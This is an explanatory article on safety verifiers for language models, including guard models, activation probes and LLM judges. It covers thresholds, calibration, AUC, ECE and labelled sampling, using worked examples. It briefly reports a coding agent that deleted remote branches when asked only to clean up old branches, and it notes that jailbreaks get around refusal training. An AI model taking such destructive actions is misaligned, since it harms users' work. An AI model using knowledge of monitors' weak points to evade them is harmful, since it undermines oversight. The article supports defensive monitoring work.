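# Calibration and accuracy in safety verifiers: when to recalibrate and when to retrain

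## What a safety verifier's score and threshold do

A safety verifier is a classifier that scores text or actions for harm or error, so that a system can block them, flag them or let them pass. The score ranges from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that harm is more likely, and the system blocks or flags anything that scores at or above a set threshold. AI companies run verifiers alongside their main language models as a second line of defence. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give the usual reason in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which is that current methods of training models to refuse harmful requests do not hold up well enough against determined users.

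Verifiers mistakenly block some harmless requests and let some harmful ones through. An operator who sees too many of either error can fix the problem in several ways, some of which take much less work than others. The choice depends on whether the problem is in the scores or the threshold.

### What verifiers check

Most verifiers check either the prompt a user sends or the response the model writes. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) call these tasks prompt classification and response classification in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. In response classification, the verifier also receives the prompt. Response classification may still catch harmful text after a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the main model's training) has worked, because the model has to write that text before anyone can use it.

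Some verifiers look for errors rather than harm. Granite Guardian, a family of models from IBM, can check whether a response is grounded, meaning that the documents supplied with the question support it. In IBM's example, the supplied document dates the first screening of Andy Warhol's film *Eat* to July 16, 1964, but the response dates it to December 24, 1922, the birthday of the man who screened the film. Granite Guardian flags the response. It can also check a language model's calls to outside software and catch, for instance, a parameter name that the software does not define.

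Agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files on a user's behalf, need a check on what they do as well as on what they write. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a verifier that examines a coding agent's riskier actions before they run. It is meant to stop actions like one in the company's incident log, where a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent issued a command to delete branches from the remote copy of the code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the verifier now runs by default on four of the company's subscription plans.

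### Guard models, probes and judges

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned on a large set of labelled examples to answer with a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Examples include Llama Guard, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) compares guard models with between one and eight billion parameters. Every item needs a full pass through the guard in addition to its pass through the main model.

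A probe avoids most of that cost. As the main model processes a prompt it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, for every token (a token is a word or a piece of one). A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. The simplest version, which Kramár and colleagues use as a baseline, multiplies the activations $x_j$ at each of the $n$ tokens by learned weights $w$, averages the results, adds a constant $b$ and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

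$$\text{score} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j + b\right), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The probe adds very little computation because the main model has already done the heavy part. Kramár and colleagues found that, on prompts asking for help with cyberattacks, their best probes did about as well as the large language models Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The work has informed the misuse probes that Google DeepMind runs in the public versions of Gemini.

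To use a language model as a judge, the operator writes a policy, gives it to the model together with the item, and asks for a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the operator can change the policy by giving the judge new text, whereas an ordinary classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples and so must be retrained. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its judge, and that the judge's reasoning takes time and computing power.

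Some evidence suggests that step-by-step reasoning is worth the extra computation. Sadhu and colleagues paired regulatory rules with cases, then deleted the rules or swapped them for others. Detection accuracy stayed the same for every guard model and probe they tested, which means those detectors' outputs depended on the case and not on the rule. Step-by-step reasoning avoided this problem. However, the test concerned compliance with regulations, and the exact wording of a rule may matter less for a verifier that checks for plainly dangerous content.

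Operators often combine these designs in a cascade, where a probe that uses little compute scores all the traffic and a model that uses more compute checks only part of it. Kramár and colleagues give the probe two thresholds. The system passes items that score at or below the lower threshold, treats items at or above the upper one as attacks, and sends everything in between to a language model for classification. Referring about 8% of items to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that in a similar system, which Anthropic ran in the background on a month of live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the whole system's refusal rate was 0.05%.

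### From a verdict to a score

A guard model's output is a word, so the score has to come from one step earlier. Before it writes a token, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and the higher the logit, the likelier the token. Liu and colleagues take the logits of the two label tokens, $z_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $z_{\text{safe}}$, ignore the rest of the vocabulary, and rescale so that the two probabilities add up to 1:

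$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}+e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

The score depends only on the gap between the two labels' logits. If the logits are equal, the score is 0.5. If the logit for "unsafe" is higher by 2, the score is 0.88. A gap of about 5.3 gives 0.995, the "probability of risk" in a worked example on IBM's model card for an earlier version of Granite Guardian. A guard model that outputs the likelier of its two labels therefore has a threshold of 0.5, even if nobody chose that number.

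A verifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 99.5% of the items it scores at 0.995 are harmful. The formula doesn't guarantee this, even though the scores look like probabilities of harm.

Some verifiers, such as the Gemini judges that Kramár and colleagues tested, return a decision without a score, so an operator has no threshold to adjust. Other verifiers have several thresholds. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a filter for Bangla prompts that refuses any prompt with an unsafe score of 0.43 or more and sends other prompts to review when the classifier is too uncertain about them. Its developers also provide a refusal threshold of 0.35 for anyone who wants to catch more harmful prompts with the same model. The guard in *PGuard* (2026) has separate thresholds for prompts and responses.

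Verifiers that score a response while the main model is still writing it also need a rule for combining the scores into one decision. A single threshold would flag isolated spikes, and a rule that waits for a long run of high scores would miss a short harmful answer. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) therefore flags a response after one very high score or two fairly high ones in a row.

### Counting the errors

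To evaluate a threshold, an operator needs a set of examples with trusted labels of harmful or benign, kept separate from the training data. At a given threshold, recall is the share of harmful items that the verifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and accuracy is the share of all items that the verifier classifies correctly. The base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, doesn't depend on the verifier, but it strongly affects precision and accuracy.

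Take an invented verifier that scores 10,000 items, of which 200 are harmful, a base rate of 2%. The scores fall into five bands.

| Mean score of band | Harmful items | Benign items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 8,600 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 600 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 400 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 150 |
| 0.95 | 120 | 50 |
| All | 200 | 9,800 |

At a threshold of 0.5 the system flags the top three bands. They hold 10 + 50 + 120 = 180 of the 200 harmful items, so recall is 90%. They also hold 400 + 150 + 50 = 600 benign items, and these are the false alarms. The verifier is right about the 180 harmful items it flags and the 9,200 benign items it passes, which makes 9,380 out of 10,000, or 93.8% accuracy. The same sums at higher thresholds give:

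| Threshold | Harmful items missed | False alarms | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 600 | 90% | 6.1% | 23.1% | 93.8% |
| 0.7 | 30 | 200 | 85% | 2.0% | 45.9% | 97.7% |
| 0.9 | 80 | 50 | 60% | 0.5% | 70.6% | 98.7% |
| Flag nothing | 200 | 0 | 0% | 0% | none | 98.0% |

Accuracy is a poor guide to setting the threshold when harmful items are rare. With 49 benign items for every harmful one, a verifier that flags nothing is 98.0% accurate, which beats the working verifier at two of its three settings. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so it mostly measures how rarely the verifier flags benign items. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 increases accuracy by one percentage point, because the verifier flags 150 fewer benign items and misses only 50 more harmful ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious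 each kind of error is, which accuracy doesn't take into account.

Precision has a different weakness, which is that it changes with the traffic even when the verifier does not. If $r$ is recall, $f$ the false-positive rate and $\pi$ the base rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

At a threshold of 0.7, the invented verifier has a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 2.0%. Its precision would be about 98% on a test set that is half harmful, 46% at the base rate of 2%, and 4% if only one item in a thousand were harmful. A verifier can therefore have high precision on a balanced benchmark even though most of the items it flags in deployment are false alarms.

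*StepShield* (2026), which tests detectors of rogue behaviour in AI agents, calculates precision at a base rate of 8.1%. A language-model judge with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate has a precision of about 0.60. A detector called StaticGuard has 86% recall but a 78% false-positive rate, so its precision is 0.089 and about nine in ten of its alarms are false.

The false-positive rate depends on which benign items the labelled set contains. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that WildGuard correctly classified only 77% of a set of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito", which is a false-positive rate of 23%. The rate on everyday traffic is likely to differ, because few people word harmless prompts this way.

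In Anthropic's tests of auto mode on real data, reducing false positives also reduced recall. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff and missed 6.6% of known dangerous actions. When a slower second stage rechecked the actions the first had flagged, the false-positive rate fell to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions missed rose to 17%. The 17% represents about nine misses out of only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

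### When a verifier blocks too much

In June 2026 Anthropic launched the model Claude Fable 5 with verifiers that it had deliberately tuned to be cautious. When a verifier fired, a less capable model answered instead, which happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that even the question "What is protein?" had set off a false alarm.

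Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what its biology classifier should catch, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic attributes the drop to the classifier getting better at telling benign requests from risky ones, which may well be right. But a looser boundary would also reduce fallbacks, and the 85% figure alone isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

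Sometimes a much smaller repair, resetting the threshold, is enough. Sadhu and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard on regulatory cases, a kind of text outside its safety training, and its F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was only 0.158. They reset the threshold using ten labelled pairs of examples, and F1 rose to 0.804. The reset worked because Qwen3Guard was already scoring most violations higher than most compliant cases, but its threshold was in the wrong place for that material.

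The invented verifier blocks too much, and its operator must decide whether to change the threshold, the scores or the model. At the current threshold of 0.5, the verifier raises 600 false alarms for every 180 harmful items it catches, and users are losing patience. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would remove 400 of the false alarms but let ten more harmful items through. The scores also look unreliable, since only 10 of the 410 items scored around 0.6 are harmful. A fitted correction could bring the scores into line with the observed frequencies. Retraining might separate the 120 harmful and 50 benign items that are now together in the top band, but it would take far more resources.

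## How accuracy, ranking and calibration differ

At its threshold of 0.5, the invented verifier classifies 93.8% of items correctly. That figure depends on how well the scores separate harmful items from benign ones and on where the operator put the threshold, but not on whether the scores can be trusted as probabilities. A verifier can rank items well and still be badly calibrated, or the reverse, so an operator has to measure ranking and calibration separately.

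### Ranking and AUC

AUC measures ranking without reference to any threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item has a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with a tie counting as half. A verifier that scores every harmful item above every benign one has an AUC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

In the invented example, each of the 120 harmful items in the top band outscores the 9,750 benign items in the lower bands and ties with the 50 in its own, which is worth 9,775 wins out of 9,800. A harmful item in the bottom band outscores nothing and ties with 8,600 benign items, so it gets 4,300. Adding up all five bands from the top gives

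$$\text{AUC} = \frac{120 \times 9775 + 50 \times 9675 + 10 \times 9400 + 10 \times 8900 + 10 \times 4300}{200 \times 9800} \approx 0.96$$

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, as *A Personalized Predictive Model that Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* (2024) explains for medical predictions. The base rate doesn't affect AUC, because each comparison is between one harmful item and one benign item, however many there are of each. But AUC also covers thresholds that no operator would choose, such as one that flags half of all benign traffic. This verifier can therefore have an AUC of 0.96 but a precision of 23% at a threshold of 0.5.

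### The calibration curve and ECE

The calibration curve gives the observed share of harmful items at each score. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, define it as

$$c(p) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X) = p]$$

where $f(X)$ is the score of item $X$, and $Y$ is 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if it is benign. A verifier is calibrated if $c(p) = p$ at every score it gives. Exact scores seldom repeat in real data, so in practice people group them into bins. The five bands of the example will do as bins.

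| Mean score | Items | Observed share harmful | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8,610 | 0.1% | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 610 | 1.6% | 28.4 |
| 0.6 | 410 | 2.4% | 57.6 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 25.0% | 55.0 |
| 0.95 | 170 | 70.6% | 24.4 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of items in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share harmful in bin } m - \text{mean score in bin } m\,\bigr|$$

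Here it comes to 14.1%. All five gaps are overestimates. The scores, read as probabilities, predict about 1,612 harmful items, but there are only 200.

ECE gives the most weight to the score bands with the most items. The bottom band contributes 8.5 of the 14.1 points, although the verifier passes those items at any sensible threshold. The band at 0.6 contributes only 2.4 points, although its scores are the most miscalibrated and an operator might well set the threshold there.

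### Good on one measure, bad on the other

A low ECE alone is no evidence that a verifier works. Suppose a verifier gives every item a score of 0.02, the base rate. Exactly 2% of the items with that score are harmful, so its ECE is zero. But its AUC is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie, and any threshold flags everything or nothing. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) notes that such a model is calibrated by definition. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) adds that, on every previously known calibration measure, always predicting the base rate gives an error at least as low as reporting the true probabilities.

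*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes the opposite case, a hypothetical model that scores every negative example just under 0.5 and every positive one just over it. If benign items get 0.49 and harmful ones 0.51, AUC is 1 and a threshold of 0.5 classifies every item correctly, yet the ECE is 49%. An operator could use this verifier without trouble as long as nobody treated its scores as probabilities.

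ECE can jump when scores barely change. On a set that is half harmful, a verifier that scores everything at 0.50 has an ECE of zero. Moving the harmful items up to 0.51 and the benign ones down to 0.49 can raise it to 49%. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) criticises ECE for jumps of this kind. The choice of bins can also hide the jump, because the measured ECE stays at zero if one bin contains both 0.49 and 0.51. Comparing the ECE of two verifiers makes sense only with the same bins and the same items.

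Real guard models show the same disagreement in a milder form. *Safety Reconstructed* compares 13 of them, using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) to measure ranking. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has the highest average AUPRC, 0.94, but only the eighth-lowest ECE, 13.8%. Llama Guard 3 has the second-lowest ECE, 9.5%, but is ninth on AUPRC. The ECE averages include an extra dataset of harmless prompts, so the two orderings aren't perfectly comparable.

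### What an increasing map of the scores changes

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Any strictly increasing map, meaning one that always gives a higher output for a higher input, keeps that order and leaves AUC as it was. Suppose the operator replaces the five scores in the example with the observed frequencies, so that 0.6 becomes 0.024 and 0.95 becomes 0.706. ECE on those items drops from 14.1% to zero, and AUC stays at 0.96. (A map that gave two bands the same score would create new ties and could change AUC.)

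The effect on accuracy depends on the threshold. If the operator leaves it at 0.5, only the top band now exceeds it, so the system flags the items that a threshold of 0.9 would have flagged on the old scores, and accuracy rises to 98.7%. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.02 to match the lower scores, the system flags the same items as before and accuracy doesn't change.

The ranking limits the accuracy that any threshold can achieve. For the invented verifier, that limit is 98.7%. Higher accuracy would require ranking harmful items above benign ones that now score higher or fall in the same band, and no threshold or increasing map can do that.

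A verifier's ranking can be usable even when its threshold is badly placed, as with Qwen3Guard on regulatory cases. In *Safety Reconstructed*, the smallest ShieldGemma model had an AUPRC of 0.91 on SafeRLHF, a set of prompts that each come with a safe and an unsafe response, but its F1 at the standard threshold of 0.5 was only 0.26. An operator who looked only at F1 might have discarded the model.

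### Splitting the loss

The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number. It is the average squared difference between the score $s_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a benign one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (s_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The invented verifier has a Brier score of 0.044 if we treat each item as having the mean score of its band. The useless verifier that always outputs 0.02 gets 0.0196, less than half as much, so it is the better of the two by Brier score alone.

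Splitting the score into parts explains the odd result. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the general form:

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

Write $s$ for an item's score, $c$ for the observed frequency of harm at that score, and $q$ for the true probability that the item is harmful given everything in it. For the Brier score the three parts are then

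$$\mathbb{E}[(s-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(s-c)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(c-q)^2] + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$$

Calibration loss is the squared gap between the scores and the calibration curve. In the example it is 0.034, about three-quarters of the total. The sum of the other two parts, called refinement error, is 0.010. The constant verifier has no calibration loss, so its total of 0.0196 is all refinement error, nearly twice that of the invented verifier.

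Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, prove a result that gives both quantities a practical meaning. Take every possible function $g$ that turns the old score into a new one:

$$\text{refinement error} = \min_g\, \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}(g(s), y)]$$

$$\text{calibration error} = \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}(s, y)] - \min_g\, \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}(g(s), y)]$$

Calibration error is the error that the best possible post-processing function $g$ would remove from the scores, and refinement error is the error that would remain. The best $g$ is the calibration curve. Because $g$ receives only the score, not the text, it gives the same output for all items with the same score.

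Berta and colleagues also analyse a simple classifier that, like the basic probe, maps a weighted sum to a score between 0 and 1. Doubling all the weights pushes every score towards 0 or 1 without changing the order. This changes the calibration error but not the refinement error, so a model's scores can be far too extreme and still rank examples as well as its features allow.

Refinement error combines grouping loss, which a better model could reduce, with irreducible loss, which no model could. At a given score, grouping loss equals the variance of the true probabilities among items with that score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues illustrate it with a calibrated cancer classifier that gives a group of people a risk of 0.6. Everyone in one subgroup has cancer, but only 20% of people in the other do. If the subgroups are equal in size, each true probability is 0.4 away from the score, so the grouping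 loss is 0.4 squared, or 0.16. The irreducible loss is 0.08, because telling the subgroups apart still leaves uncertainty about who has cancer in the 20% subgroup.

The top band of the invented example, with 120 harmful and 50 benign items, shows why the difference matters for safety verifiers. The items might all be borderline, with about seven in ten qualified reviewers calling each one harmful. In that case, the band's refinement error is all irreducible, and retraining on the same labels and inputs would not reduce it. Or the band might hold 120 plainly harmful items and 50 plainly benign ones that share some vocabulary with them. In that case, the refinement error is all grouping loss, and a better model could separate the items. AUC, ECE and the Brier score are identical in the two cases, so telling them apart takes information beyond the scores and one label per item.

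### Confidence in a label is not the probability of harm

Papers on guard models often report the ECE of something other than the probability of harm. Liu and colleagues, for example, use the model's confidence in the label it chose. A prompt with an unsafe score of 0.1 gets the label "safe" with a confidence of 0.9, so it falls in the same bin as a prompt with an unsafe score of 0.9. The ECE then measures the gap between confidence and the share of correct labels in each bin.

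Calibration errors among items labeled harmful and items labeled harmless can cancel out. Suppose 100 items score 0.9 and 50 of them are harmful, while 900 items score 0.1 and 50 of them are harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, the verifier labels 50 of the first group and 850 of the second correctly. Its confidence in each label is 0.9 and 900 of the 1,000 labels are correct, so the ECE of confidence is zero, even though only half of the items scored 0.9 are harmful.

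Comparing a verifier's confidence in its labels with its accuracy can even give the wrong direction for the error. At a threshold of 0.5, the invented verifier has an average confidence of 87.4% in its labels and is right 93.8% of the time, so it looks underconfident. But its scores, read as probabilities of harm, are about eight times too high on average.

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models and found most of them overconfident in their labels. WildGuard reached an F1 of 0.93 on jailbreak prompts but had an ECE of 34.9%. Such findings help an operator who wants to send uncertain verdicts to a human reviewer, but an operator choosing a score threshold needs the calibration curve for harm. *Safety Reconstructed* uses both conventions, computing ECE on confidence and the Brier score on the probability that an item is unsafe.

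### Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured error rates, calibration and the ranking of errors on the same items. The benchmark has about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, with 198 to 200 drawn from each of seven public test sets: BeaverTails, XSTest, Ethics, WildGuard, Aegis, ToxiChat and ToxiGen. The sets cover prompts, responses, dialogues, described actions and statements about social groups.

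Hu ran six general-purpose open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, four guard models and three others for reference. Each general-purpose model chose between A (flag) and B (do not flag). Its confidence was the higher of the two options' probabilities, so the ECE again measures the calibration of confidence in the chosen label.

To measure the ranking of errors, Hu sorted the items by confidence and calculated the error rate among the most confident ones at every cut-off. The area under the resulting curve, AURC, is low when a model makes few mistakes and makes them mostly at low confidence. AUC, despite the similar name, compares harmful items with benign ones rather than right verdicts with wrong ones.

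| Model | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Harmful items missed | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.8% | 0.082 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% | 19.5% | 0.096 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 40.3% | 10.2% | 19.7% | 0.137 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.7% | 0.246 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8% | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (unranked) | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 0.048 |

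Hu left Qwen2.5-32B out of the ranking because its runs mixed two levels of numerical precision. Among the five ranked models, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest ECE but misses more than half of the harmful items. This is possible because a model that is right two-thirds of the time, with two-thirds confidence in each answer, has an ECE of zero whichever items it gets wrong. For example, OLMo marked as benign a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Llama-3.1-8B makes the opposite error and flags 85% of benign items, including someone's account of coming out to their parents.

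Hu also asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For all six general-purpose models, stated confidence was better calibrated than the token probabilities but worse at ranking errors. OLMo's ECE fell from 12.7% to 4.0%, while its AURC rose from 0.246 to 0.305.

The general-purpose models were overconfident, with an average confidence of 94% and an average accuracy of 74%. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the gap between the two options' logits by one fitted number, the temperature. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. Over 20 random splits of the data, half for fitting and half for testing, ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model. Mistral's fell from 19.8% to 3.5%.

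Temperature scaling did not change any verdicts. Dividing the logit by 9 turns a score of 0.99 into about 0.62, which is still above 0.5, so Llama's ECE fell from 36.8% to 11.8% while it still flagged 85% of benign items. Scaling also kept the items in the same order of confidence, so it did not change how much human review helps. Sending the least confident half of the items to reviewers cuts the error rate on the rest from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo.

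Moving the threshold would change the balance between false alarms and misses. Hu concludes that the choice of model sets this balance, since neither temperature scaling nor review changes it, but every verdict in the study comes from picking the more likely option. Hu doesn't measure AUC, so the results don't show whether a higher threshold would make Llama perform acceptably.

One reference model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with further training on reasoning, flagged 16.5% of benign items and missed 20.8% of harmful ones. Its AURC was 0.121 instead of 0.300, which means that more changed than the cut-off between the two options. But the model also reasoned before each verdict, so the improvement can't be attributed to the training alone.

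The four guard models had fewer false alarms and a lower ECE than the average for the general-purpose models on the six sets Hu used for this comparison. Their recall varied a lot. WildGuard missed 10.9% of harmful items, though its training data overlapped with one of the sets. ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

The figures in the table are for each model with one particular prompt, and some of the error rates depend heavily on that prompt. When Hu replaced the letters with "flag" and "do not flag", the share of immoral actions that OLMo missed in the Ethics set fell from 80% to 2%, but its false-positive rate on that set rose from 3% to 73%. Llama's false-positive rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%.

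### What balanced sets cannot show about live traffic

Half of Hu's items are harmful, which prevents a model from scoring well by flagging everything or nothing. Live traffic usually contains far less harm, and calibration depends on the share of items that are harmful. If the invented verifier were tested on a set that was half harmful, with the same mix of scores within each class, its recall, false-positive rate and AUC would stay the same, but its ECE would fall from 14.1% to 6.3%. Of the items scored around 0.6, 55% would be harmful, which is close to the score. In live traffic with a base rate of 2%, about 98% of items with that score are benign. A temperature fitted on balanced data can therefore produce scores that are far too high in deployment, even though they are well calibrated on the benchmark.

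Hu does allow for the base rate when comparing costs. With $\pi$ as the base rate and $\lambda$ as the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, the cost of a model is

$$R = (1-\pi)\times\text{false-positive rate} + \pi\lambda\times\text{miss rate}$$

If misses and false alarms count equally, OLMo has the lowest expected error rate of the general-purpose models when harm is rare, despite its misses. At a base rate of 2%, its expected error rate is 0.107, against 0.184 for Qwen2.5-32B. However, a verifier that flags nothing would have an error rate of only 0.02.

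That calculation assumes the false-positive rates would be the same on everyday traffic, which is doubtful for a set like XSTest, whose harmless prompts look alarming. The sets are also too small to measure the rates that matter in a large deployment. With about 700 benign items in all, a single false alarm is a rate of 0.14%, nearly three times the 0.05% refusal rate Anthropic measured for a whole system on live traffic.

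## Setting a threshold from labelled examples

To set a threshold, an operator needs a labelled sample of live traffic, because a benchmark in which half the examples are harmful doesn't represent that traffic. The operator also needs a rule for choosing a threshold from the labels, such as weighing the harm from false positives against the harm from false negatives, or limiting the false-positive rate.

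### Drawing the sample

The simplest labelled set is a random sample of live traffic. Every item has the same chance of selection, so recall, precision and the base rate in the sample are direct estimates of their values in the traffic. However, random sampling requires a lot of labelling when harmful items are rare. Finding 200 harmful items takes about 10,000 labels at a base rate of 2%, and about 200,000 at 0.1%. Meta, which estimates how often its users see content that breaks its rules, says that rarely viewed violations require very large samples.

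A cheaper method is to sample more heavily where harm is likely and correct for it afterwards. Pinterest does this every day with the risk scores from its own safety models, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain. An image's chance of selection is proportional to the number of times users saw it, multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant. The constant gives even the lowest-scoring images some chance of selection. If each item counts once, as a prompt would, and $p_i$ is the chance of drawing item $i$, the estimated base rate is

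$$\hat\pi = \frac{\sum_i y_i/p_i}{\sum_i 1/p_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a benign one. An item with a tenth of the chance of selection counts ten times as much. The risk score affects which items get a label but never serves as the label.

Suppose the invented verifier flags 780 items at a threshold of 0.5 and passes 9,220. The operator labels all the flagged items but only one in ten of the passed ones. If two of those 922 passed items are harmful, the operator estimates that the verifier missed 20 harmful items in total. This gives the correct recall of 180 out of 200, or 90%, with 1,702 labels instead of 10,000. But the estimate of 20 misses depends on two items. A 95% interval for the number of misses runs from about 2 to 72, so recall could be from 71% to 99%.

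Dobi and colleagues monitor this problem with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The 1,702 labels above are equivalent to about 1,075 equally weighted ones. For rare harms, they treat the number of harmful items in the sample as the main constraint. They advise relying on the risk score only as much as needed to find enough harmful items, because heavier reliance lets a few items with large weights dominate the estimate. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) finds that Poisson sampling, where each item enters the sample independently with its own probability, gives better estimates than the more familiar importance sampling.

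Labelling only the items that the verifier flags, where most of the harmful ones are, is enough to measure precision but not recall. The difference matters legally in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that "accuracy" should mean precision and recall. They show in simulations that stratified sampling, which divides the traffic into groups by classifier score and samples each group at its own rate, reduces the labelling needed to estimate recall.

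Labelling only flagged items also distorts the choice of threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the invented verifier's operator would find 180 harmful items and never learn of the other 20. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would still catch 170 of them, which would look like 94% recall (170 of 180) when true recall would be 85% (170 of 200). The operator also couldn't evaluate a threshold below 0.5, because no item scoring below 0.5 would have a label. User reports don't replace the missing labels. At Pinterest, confirmed reports correlate only weakly with the measured share of views that go to violating content.

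### Errors in the labels

People who label the same item often disagree. A common remedy is to collect three labels and take the majority. If each labeller is wrong on 5% of items, independently of the others, the majority is wrong on only 0.7%. This helps less with borderline items, because all three labellers tend to make the same mistake when the policy is unclear.

Pinterest uses a language model to label most of its samples, and tests that model against majority votes of three people and against a reference set labelled by policy experts. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes how the company builds and extends the reference set. Dobi and colleagues report that the language model cut the cost of labelling more than tenfold at comparable quality. An operator who copies this approach should check that the labelling model doesn't make the same mistakes as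 the verifier, since a shared mistake would count as a correct decision.

When harm is rare, false positives among the labels do more damage than missed harm. If a labeller recognises a share $r$ of harmful items and wrongly marks a share $f$ of benign ones as harmful, the measured base rate is

$$\pi_{\text{measured}} = r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)$$

Suppose a labeller recognises 95% of harmful items and mislabels 1% of benign ones. Out of 10,000 items with a true base rate of 2%, this labeller marks 288 as harmful, and 98 of those are benign. If the labelling errors are independent of the verifier's scores, nearly all of the 98 have low scores and are counted as misses. At a threshold of 0.7, measured recall is then 57%, although true recall is 85%. An operator who trusted the measured figure might retrain the verifier when the fault was in the labels.

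Solving the equation for $\pi$ gives a corrected base rate, $(\pi_{\text{measured}} - f)/(r - f)$, which here returns the true 2%. Correcting recall is harder, because the operator also has to know where in the score range the label errors fall. Experts at Pinterest usually find that wrongly labelled items are borderline rather than plainly benign, so the errors may cluster at middling scores. The most useful items to recheck are those labelled harmful that have a low score and a large weight. When a measurement changes unexpectedly, Pinterest sends experts the items labelled harmful that most influence it.

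The labelled set must also exclude the verifier's training examples and near-duplicates of them. A verifier usually separates examples it has trained on better than new ones, so a threshold chosen on them looks better than it is. The same happens to a lesser degree when an operator picks the best of many thresholds on one labelled set and reports its error rates from that set. An operator with enough labels can avoid this by choosing the threshold on one half of the set and measuring the errors on the other.

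### How precise the estimates are

The invented verifier catches 170 of 200 harmful items at a threshold of 0.7, but another random sample would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for shares, gives the range of true values that fit the data:

$$\frac{\hat r + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

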